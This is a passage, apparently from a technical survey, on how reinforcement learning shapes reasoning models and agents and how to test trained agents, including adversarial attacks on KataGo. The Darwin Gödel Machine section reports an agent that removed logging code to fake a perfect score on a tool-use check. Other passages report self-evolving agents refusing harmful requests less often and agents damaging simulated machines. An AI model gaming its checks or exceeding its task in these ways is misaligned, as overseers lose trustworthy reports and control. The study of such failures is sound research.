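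*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Developers who use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check should therefore recalibrate it after training.

### Clipping limits and other remedies

The usual entropy bonus worked poorly in Cui and colleagues' tests. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, and 0.01 made it rise uncontrollably. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other baselines. A penalty on distance from the starting model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered performance.

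A more targeted remedy is to change PPO's clipping limit, which GRPO also uses. Under the usual limit of 20% in both directions, a token's probability needs at least 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50%. Raising only the upper limit to 28% reduces the minimum to 16. Tokens that are already likely gain less, because a token at 90% cannot rise by even 20%.

Cui and colleagues compared this higher limit with two of their own methods, which act directly on high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov picks a few of these tokens at random and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps them in but penalises changes to their probabilities. Each method affects at most 0.2% of tokens. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests, recalculated from the individual results because the published averages differ from the recalculated ones by up to 1.3 points.

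| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

With the higher limit, the larger model's score on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 21.8 to 35.6, but its score on the easier MATH-500 fell from 84.2 to 77.2. Training also became unstable later on. The covariance methods did better, but the team that ran the comparison also developed them. An engineer could still try the higher limit first, because it requires changing only one setting, and switch to KL-Cov if performance starts to fall.

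### Does training add abilities or narrow the model?

Pass@k is the proportion of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. This would happen on a two-problem test if the model solved the problems in 40% and 2% of attempts before training, and in 95% and 0.1% afterward.

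| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 48% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

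Because a model can guess the right number in 256 attempts without solving the problem, Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The same crossover appeared in programming tests, which leave little room for guessing. The trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the result, since it still fell behind when they raised its sampling randomness to match the base model's entropy.

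Newer results support much of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model always chose its most likely token, it solved these problems only after training. With random sampling, it solved each of them within 64 attempts even before training. Much of the improvement from short training came from formatting, though longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

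Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in an answer where variety disappears. They used Countdown, the puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. These are the results of training a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO:

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
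|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training at first widened the range of solutions, partly because the base model rarely used the required format, but later narrowed it. The final model was worse than the one from step 150 on every measure in the table. Most of the narrowing happened at the first operation. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening that led to a valid solution, the final model completed a solution with that opening in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% when it chose its own opening. It could still complete many of these solutions but rarely started them. Blending some of its later layers with weights saved at step 50 increased the share of solutions it found by 37% without lowering pass@1, which is a reason to keep early checkpoints.

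A small number of token choices can also account for most of the gain in accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was alone enough to raise its pass@1 to 13.2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, though the combination required running both models for every token.

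This result shows that a model can have most of the accuracy without all of the narrowing. It doesn't rule out that training taught the model something new, because the borrowed tokens come from the trained model and may reflect what it learned.

Researchers on the other side of the dispute point to training that lasts longer or uses better-chosen problems. NVIDIA researchers reported in 2025 that in their ProRL experiments, prolonged training on varied tasks enabled a small model to solve problems its base model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the order and difficulty of training problems can extend what a model solves. Standard training gets no signal from a problem the model never solves, so easier problems have to come first.

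If a model fails every attempt at a problem before training, that is only limited evidence that later success reflects a new ability. A model that fails 256 times out of 256 could still have a true success rate as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a training run that makes 100,000 attempts at such problems could produce over 1,000 successes to reinforce. To tell a new ability from a rare one, researchers need to measure how rare the behaviour was before training.

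### How many successes a run needs

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games about obstacles such as a locked chest. A key usually opens the chest, though it sometimes fails by chance. In a few games the key never works, and the player needs a hammer. After two failures, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The researchers wrote the games themselves, so they could control exactly how rare this switch was in the training data.

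Reinforcement learning improved the models' decisions in these games as long as the switch was common enough. When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions, the models learned to switch in 9 out of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16 attempts. When it made up 1 in 232 or fewer, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs. In those 90 runs, training cut the small initial probability of the switch by a quarter to a half, because the successes it reinforced came from the key.

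Individual runs were nearly all-or-nothing. The models had nine rules to learn, each for a different obstacle and tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of them, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. One number, which the experimenters calculated from the base model before training, predicted the outcome well:

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of (1 − (1 − q)^N)

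Here q is the chance that one attempt at the group's problem switches to the new action and succeeds, and N is the number of attempts in the group. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80.

The formula explains why larger groups can be worse for the same budget. Suppose a run has 102,400 attempts, 5% of problems need the hammer, and each attempt at one of those problems has a 1% chance of using it successfully. Groups of 4 cover 25,600 problems, of which 1,280 need the hammer, and about 50 groups are expected to include a successful use. Groups of 256 cover only 400 problems, of which 20 need the hammer, and about 18 groups are expected to include one. In the experiments, 9 out of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned the switch, compared with 1 out of 10 with groups of 256. When the runs with groups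 of 256 were shown the same 400 problems eight times each, 10 out of 10 learned it.

With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs also overcame the apparent limit and learned the switch that appeared in 1 in 232 decisions. Whether a developer concluded that reinforcement learning only narrows a model or that it adds abilities would have depended on how long they trained. In one run, the model never tried the new tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A model can therefore learn to solve a problem it never solved in training, if it succeeds often enough on similar ones.

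These models had at most 85 million parameters and played only one kind of game. The threshold of 35 changed with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, so that number won't apply to a large model. But a developer can estimate q by sampling the base model, and then compare possible group sizes and budgets before paying for a run.

### When sampling and training software disagree

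Entropy collapse usually slows a run gradually, but differences in the software can make an improving run fail within a few steps. Large systems often sample answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate the updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The learner then updates its policy with answers sampled from a slightly different one.

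Small differences add up over a long answer. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities for each token differ by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1% of the token's probability. Over 10,000 tokens, the error in the whole answer's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The training program could then easily compute a probability for the answer that is 2.7 times higher or lower than it was when sampled. If every token's probability were off by 0.1% in the same direction, the factor would be about 22,000.

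The errors can also compound. A badly weighted update can push the policy towards unusual tokens, for which the sampler's and the training program's probabilities may differ more, making the next update worse. PPO's clipping gives little protection if the training program recalculates the old probabilities itself, because the clipped ratio then uses only the training program's probabilities and doesn't reflect how they differ from the sampler's.

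One remedy multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the sampler, and caps the ratio so that a few tokens cannot dominate. This takes little computation, but the cap leaves some of the error in place. Running both programs with higher numerical precision or identical calculations removes more of the cause but may slow sampling. In either case, the engineer should record both programs' log-probabilities for the same tokens throughout the run. If the gap between them grows while the reward is still rising, that is a reason to stop and correct the software before changing the entropy bonus or the learning rate.

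### Repetition in multi-turn agents

An agent that acts over many turns, for example by calling tools or playing a game, can also collapse by repeating itself. Its earlier text becomes part of the input for the next turn, so a phrase or plan that it has already repeated can become more likely to appear again. The reward often comes only at the end and reinforces every turn of a successful attempt, including the repeated text.

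In the RAGEN experiments, Zihan Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on small multi-turn tasks such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agents' reasoning often shrank to a few stock phrases, a pattern the researchers call the echo trap. Differences in reward between attempts at the same task tended to narrow before the average reward fell. The gradients suddenly grew larger as performance collapsed, and the runs did not recover.

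Repetition is harmful because an agent needs only one good change of plan to recover from a mistake. If it has a 10% chance of trying something different in each of ten turns, it will do so at least once in 65% of attempts. If training lowers the chance to 1%, that share falls to 10%.

The RAGEN team's main remedy for collapse was to train only on the tasks whose outcomes varied most between attempts. Combined with a learned baseline, a higher upper clipping limit and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this delayed or prevented collapse. Cui and colleagues also left out problems for which all eight answers were right or all wrong. Filtering saves computation on tasks from which the agent has little left to learn, but it cannot help the agent learn a task at which it never succeeds. The agent then needs easier versions of the task, more attempts or a few worked examples.

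### Agents that rewrite their own code

Selection can also act on whole agents while the language model inside them stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and a program that gives it tools, instructions and a workflow. In every round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent examines its own failures and rewrites its program to produce a new agent. The system then scores the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

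The archive keeps mediocre agents because one may lead to a better agent, just as MAP-Elites keeps slow gaits. Agents with higher scores and fewer children are more likely to be picked as parents. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. A version without an archive, which always built on the latest agent, improved less.

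Luck inflates such gains because the agent was chosen as the best of many. If 80 equally good agents each attempt 60 tasks and solve half of them on average, the best score will be about 16 percentage points too high. A gain of 30 points is too large to be luck alone, but testing the chosen agent on new tasks would measure the gain more fairly.

In the same project, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run a tool, such as a set of tests, and they measured this with markers in the agents' logs. One agent in the lineage gamed the measurement and got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, which left the fault in place. The researchers could trace this because they had kept every version of the code. An evaluator can prevent this shortcut by running the scoring code and its logs outside anything the agent can edit.

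Agents that modify themselves may also lose safe behaviour that nobody scores. Shao and colleagues, who introduced the term "misevolution" in 2025, reported that agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they built up memories of past successes. This could happen without selection for harm if an agent stores only completed tasks, because its memory would then contain no examples in which refusing was right.

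### Training on tasks the model writes

When a model runs out of training problems, it can write its own. Typically, one copy of the model proposes problems and another solves them. The proposer gets the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right about half the time, which prevents the disengagement that Watson and Pollack saw when one population got too far ahead of the other. For programming problems, the computer can check the answer by running the code.

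Without such a check, the system needs another source of correct answers. R-Zero, a system from 2025, uses the solver's most common answer. Its developers found that as the problems got harder, fewer of these answers were right. If 45% of the solver's attempts give the right answer and 55% agree on the same wrong one, the system rewards the mistake, which becomes more common in the next round. The solver's attempts then agree more often, so the training score looks good while accuracy falls. A developer can catch this by testing the solver on problems that have independently checked answers and are never used in training.

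Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, argue that adding a second model as a checker does not solve this, because the two models can drift into accepting each other's errors. Their own agents got feedback from a computer system instead. An agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model wrote and ran code in a network of simulated Linux machines to free up storage space. The experimenters kept the records of attempts that gained space, trained the original model on them to produce the next version, and repeated this until they had 13 versions.

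Three lineages started from the same model. All three trained on every earlier data set up to version 5. After that, one continued to use all the data, one used only the latest three data sets, and one used its best three. The table shows the average number of gigabytes gained per run in separate tests.

| Version | All data | Latest three | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
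| 5 | 19.9 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 26.1 | 14.7 | 18.9 |
| 11 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| 12 | 22.3 | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| 13 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 9.5 |

The lineage trained on its best data collapsed at version 12. Dodgson and colleagues think that choosing the best data from different periods mixed incompatible strategies. But version 12 trained on data from versions 8, 10 and 11, nearly the same as the latest three, and version 11 had done well on data from versions 8, 9 and 10. Version 13 trained on the same data as version 12 and did equally badly, which suggests a problem in the data rather than an unlucky training run. Dodgson and colleagues describe the rule for choosing the best data in two ways, by the share of code that ran and by the space the code freed.

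The experiment can't show which rule is best because it had only one lineage per rule. Even at version 2, when all three lineages still followed the same rule, one gained nearly four times as much space as another.

The experiment involves selection, since the outcome of an attempt decides whether the next version learns from it. This selection acts on behaviour within a lineage, because each new version replaces the last one whether or not it is better. Dodgson and colleagues chose free storage as a score and instructed the agent to pursue it, although they say that the set-up has no proxy to exploit. Some agents damaged the simulated machines so badly that the experimenters had to create new ones.

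The way they assigned credit also favoured code that failed at first. In two lineages, from version 6 onwards, the agent's code never ran correctly at the first attempt, although most of it ran in the end. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to fail on purpose so that they could use the error messages to explore. A simpler possible explanation is that every step of a successful attempt got equal credit, so an attempt with two corrections produced five training examples instead of three. Failed first tries followed by corrections would then have become more common in the training data even if they were of no use. The agents also lost a little general skill. By version 13, the model's score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, had fallen from 77.6% to between 74.1% and 75.6%.

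### Hardship in a survival game

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, also describes pressure on language-model agents, but most of the 22 games in that study contain only hardship. The title refers to a psychological law by which performance is best at a medium level of stress. Sixteen agents, all run by the same fixed language model, moved around a grid, gathered food, traded and fought. Each paid a fixed amount of food per turn and died when it ran out. Pasichnyk varied this cost and counted the trades:

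| Food cost per turn | Trades | Length of game (turns) | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure. The total number of trades does peak there, but at the highest cost in the table the game lasted only 20 turns. That game had twice as many trades per turn as at the lowest cost, even though fewer agents were alive. At even higher costs, the agents mostly moved around looking for food and died within 5 to 12 turns. Most settings had only one game, so the peak of 29 trades may be partly luck.

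Agents died in these games, but the survivors passed nothing on to the next game, and the language model never changed. The results therefore show how one model responds to scarcity, but can't show what kind of agent scarcity would produce over generations.

Another game allowed reproduction and had a low food cost. The agents made no attacks, compared with 76 in a game with the same food cost but no reproduction. According to the abstract, all agents survive under this kind of pressure, but the results list 12 survivors out of 19. The game also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions, so reproduction may not explain the lack of attacks. Offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' attributes, such as strength and charisma, so selection could act on those attributes. But only three births occurred in 40 turns, and the same fixed model made every decision for both parents and offspring.

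## Testing whether the selected behaviour will hold

A training score measures an agent's performance under the conditions that selected it. An engineer planning to use the agent also needs to know what happens when those conditions change. The six tests below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. Each can reveal some of the four instabilities (brittle behaviour, collapse, cycling and the loss of earlier skills) but misses others, so passing one test doesn't make the rest unnecessary.

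### Fresh episodes

The engineer first freezes the agent and runs it on new episodes, because luck has probably inflated the score that got it selected. Suppose it completes 512 independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^512, which falls to 5% at p = 0.58%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of episodes, gives nearly the same limit.

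| Episodes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 512 | 0.58% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent that runs 10,000 episodes a day could fail 58 times a day and still be within the failure-rate limit for 512 test episodes. That limit holds only if the episodes are independent. If the simulator has only eight starting positions and nothing else varies, the 512 episodes repeat the same eight tests, and the limit rises to 31%.

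The limit on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those tested. Suppose the agent always fails in a situation that comes up in one test episode in 1,000. A test of 512 episodes has a 60% chance of never including that situation. The limit is still correct, since the failure rate under test conditions is only 0.1%, but an opponent who can create the situation at will beats the agent every time.

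The upper limit is also a poor estimate for comparing agents. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose agent A has no failures in 512 episodes and agent B has 15 in 5,120. The upper limit is 0.58% for A and 0.45% for B, so B looks more reliable. But if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate is 0.19% for A and 0.31% for B.

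Testing an agent on new episodes can reveal whether small differences in starting conditions disrupt its behaviour. It can't show whether further training would make the agent collapse or cycle, and it reveals a lost skill only if some of the episodes require that skill.

### Several training runs

Next, the engineer repeats the whole training run from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the chance events of each run. Episodes are the right unit for judging one finished agent. But a training method produces a different agent from each seed, and extra episodes with one agent reveal nothing about the others. Suppose the agents from one method differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 10 points, and each agent's score varies between episodes by 30. The standard error of the method's average score is then

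√(10² / number of runs + 30² / total number of episodes)

| Runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.3 |

With five runs, collecting a hundred times as many episodes hardly reduces the error. An engineer who treated 1,000 episodes from a single run as 1,000 tests of the method would calculate a standard error of 0.95, about a tenth of the true standard error.

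In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games to test how reliably a few runs can show which algorithm is better. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. Researchers comparing median scores over the games needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably, and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. Some researchers had also reported the highest score during training instead of the final one, which changed the results by more than the real differences between algorithms and made one algorithm, CURL, look better than another that was probably superior.

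Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The "middle half" averages in the Brax and reset experiments are interquartile means. Suppose eight runs score 5, 52, 56, 68, 70, 74, 78 and 197. The ordinary mean is 75, which depends heavily on the run that scored 197. The interquartile mean is the average of 56, 68, 70 and 74, which is 67.

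To put an interval around this figure, the engineer draws eight scores at random from the eight, allowing repeats, and calculates their interquartile mean. The engineer repeats this a few thousand times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is a bootstrap confidence interval. With several tasks, the engineer draws separately within each task. On the Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found these intervals reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. A handful of runs on a single task is too little data for the bootstrap, so it is better to report every score.

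The interquartile mean can hide collapses. It leaves out the run that scored 5, and up to a quarter of the runs could collapse without lowering it much. The engineer should therefore also report the share of runs above an acceptable score, here seven out of eight above 50. If one run in five collapses, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all look healthy. Ten healthy runs are still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for episodes.

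Repeated runs are the best test for collapse that happens with only some random seeds. They don't reveal a weakness that every run shares unless researchers also test for it.

### Changed conditions

To test directly for brittle behaviour, the engineer varies the environment more widely than in training, and adds physical trials if the agent will control a machine. The test also includes tasks from early in training, which can reveal lost skills.

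Changing one property at a time shows which one matters but misses failures that occur only when properties combine. Suppose a robot falls only when the floor is in the most slippery tenth of its range and the load is in the heaviest tenth. If the engineer varies one and keeps the other normal, the robot never falls. Drawing both at random produces the combination in 1% of episodes, so 100 episodes miss it 37% of the time. Testing every combination of extremes finds it in four conditions, but ten properties would need 1,024. These methods also cover only the properties that the engineer thought of changing, and they do not detect cycling or show how further training will go.

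### Changed parameters

Next, the engineer adds noise to the weights of copies of the agent and tests them, as Lehman, Chen and colleagues did with their humanoid controllers. Gradually increasing the noise shows how large a change to the weights the behaviour survives, which is useful to know before rounding the weights to save memory or training the agent further.

Suppose the score halves when the noise added to the weights has a standard deviation of 0.0005, and training typically moves a weight by 0.0001 per update. If updates went in random directions, 25 of them would add up to a change of that size. This is a good reason to save the weights before training and take smaller steps, though it does not prove that training will do harm, because real updates are meant to raise the score.

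The test can give early warning of collapse and shows whether the behaviour is brittle to changes in the weights. It does not detect cycling, and it cannot replace testing under changed conditions, because a network that tolerates noise in its weights may still fail in a noisy environment.

### Successive checkpoints

If training will continue, the engineer should also compare versions of the agent saved along the way. For competing agents, a Master Tournament or a table of results for every version against every other can reveal cycling. For an agent that works alone, the engineer runs each saved version on a fixed set of episodes for every skill it needs, including skills that no longer affect the training score. A drop in one skill suggests forgetting, while a drop in all of them suggests collapse.

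Confirming a small drop in performance takes many episodes. If success on an early skill falls from 90% to 84%, the difference has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points with 200 episodes per checkpoint, so it could be chance. With 500 episodes per checkpoint, the standard error is 2.1 points and the drop is probably real. Checkpoints from one run may also share a weakness that comparing them with each other won't reveal.

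### An opponent that never stands up

To find such blind spots, the engineer can train a new opponent to make the finished agent fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated robots that had learned by self-play against older versions of their opponents. They froze each robot, the victim, which made it part of the environment for the new opponent, the adversary, so they could train the adversary with ordinary PPO and a reward for winning. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

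In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line that a humanoid blocker defends. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. An engineer who had tested the runner only against those blockers would have thought it robust.

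The attack worked better against some victims than others. In a sumo game, where a fighter who falls loses, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. It also performed poorly against four-legged robots, perhaps because an opponent with fewer joints controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes.

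Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate in the running game to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversary lost the ability to beat the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

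### How KataGo loses to a beginner's strategy

The robots were less skilled than people, so their weaknesses might have come from limited ability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used a far stronger victim, KataGo, a free Go program that learned by self-play. KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search. The size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo considers per move.

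The adversary could query KataGo's network while planning its moves but had no access to the weights. It trained against early versions of KataGo first, then against stronger ones as it improved. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

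They trained a second adversary against the patched program. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. These are the results against KataGo without the patch:

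| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo plays much better than any person. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost most games to the adversary, though the sample was 50 games and the 95% interval for the adversary's win rate is about 58% to 84%. More search therefore reduces the weakness but is not a practical way to remove it.

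The adversary plays Go badly, even though its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how a novice on the team beat it. Another member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

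### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo, even when that version used only 32 visits (search steps) per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

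Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In one alternative, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view from small neighbourhoods. They then attacked each defended program:

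| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

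In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the move.

The win rates are hard to interpret without the number of visits. The separate adversary's win rate drops from 81% to 4% at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website. The ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version drops from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. So the defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The transformer program was also a weaker player and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top professionals.

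The nine-round experiment shows that comparing checkpoints can be misleading. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. This pattern fits an arms race without cycling, yet the final version lost 42% of games to the ninth adversary. All the adversaries captured rings. The rings differed in size and arrangement in ways that people find minor, but KataGo's defence against one arrangement did not carry over to the next. Training the adversaries also took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from.

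The convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause, because the transformer was also beaten, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A plausible explanation, from a comment on *Beyond the Board*, is that rings are rare in self-play, so the program has too few examples to learn them well, and each adversary finds only one or two of the many flaws that remain. Training against a varied population, as PSRO does, might produce more positions with rings, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

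### Strength on average and weakness in places

KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but he started with a two-stone advantage worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that people cannot beat AI in an even game. The expert who used the ring attack beat an earlier version even after giving it a nine-stone advantage. Shin's match does not show whether that attack would still work.

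People had used KataGo as a practice partner since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Ordinary opponents try to play well, so they rarely create the positions in which KataGo fails. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the adversary, although Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become rare among strong players. A rating based on games between good players would not have revealed this cycle.

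The adversary could practise against a frozen copy and query its network, but the expert needed only game records to learn the attack. He also used it to beat Leela Zero, another strong program. The trained adversary itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. These rates are low, but a strategy that loses to amateurs should never beat such programs. If an agent's opponents get neither a copy nor records of its games, the failure rate on fresh episodes may be a better guide to its performance.

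Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the sumo results show that an attack can largely fail. A designer should expect that an agent can be strong on average and still have severe weaknesses, but should not assume that every agent has one that is easy to find.

### Searching hard enough

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers that differed only in their hyperparameters. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest against another, so an engineer needs to tune the attacker to each agent. If only 5% of settings produce a successful attacker, five random settings will all miss the weakness 77% of the time, and an engineer would need to try 59 to have a 95% chance of finding it.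 The results should include the average over the few strongest attackers, since the average over all of them would hide the weakness.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a fixed agent does badly. Instead of training an opponent, it uses quality-diversity search, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites. A similar search over friction, load and starting position could test a robot that has no opponents.

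Cooperative tasks need a different kind of adversary, because a partner can always ruin the result by refusing to help. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary adversary reduced every victim's reward to zero by not collecting coins, which revealed nothing about the victims. "Rational" adversaries, which the method prevents from sabotaging their own interests, exposed real weaknesses. In a cooking game, one exposed its partner's reliance on both players moving around each other clockwise.

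Testing an agent against an adversary mainly reveals brittle behaviour. It doesn't detect collapse, and it detects cycling or lost skills only if the engineer keeps the adversary and plays it against later versions of the agent.

### From warning sign to next test

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Score drops sharply on fresh episodes | Lucky selection, or too few starting conditions during selection | Retest the runners-up on the same new episodes, then vary the starts |
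| Some training runs succeed and others fail | Collapse, or a good solution that runs find only by luck | Compare checkpoints from the failed runs to see whether they ever worked |
| A small change in the environment causes failure | Reliance on a regularity in the training conditions | Vary that property alone, then in combination with others |
| A little noise in the weights ruins the score | A sharp peak | Continue training a copy with small steps and compare its checkpoints |
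| A new version beats the last one but loses to older ones | Cycling | Play all saved versions against each other and against opponents from another run |
| An earlier skill declines while the training score rises | Forgetting | Test that skill at every checkpoint to find when the decline began |
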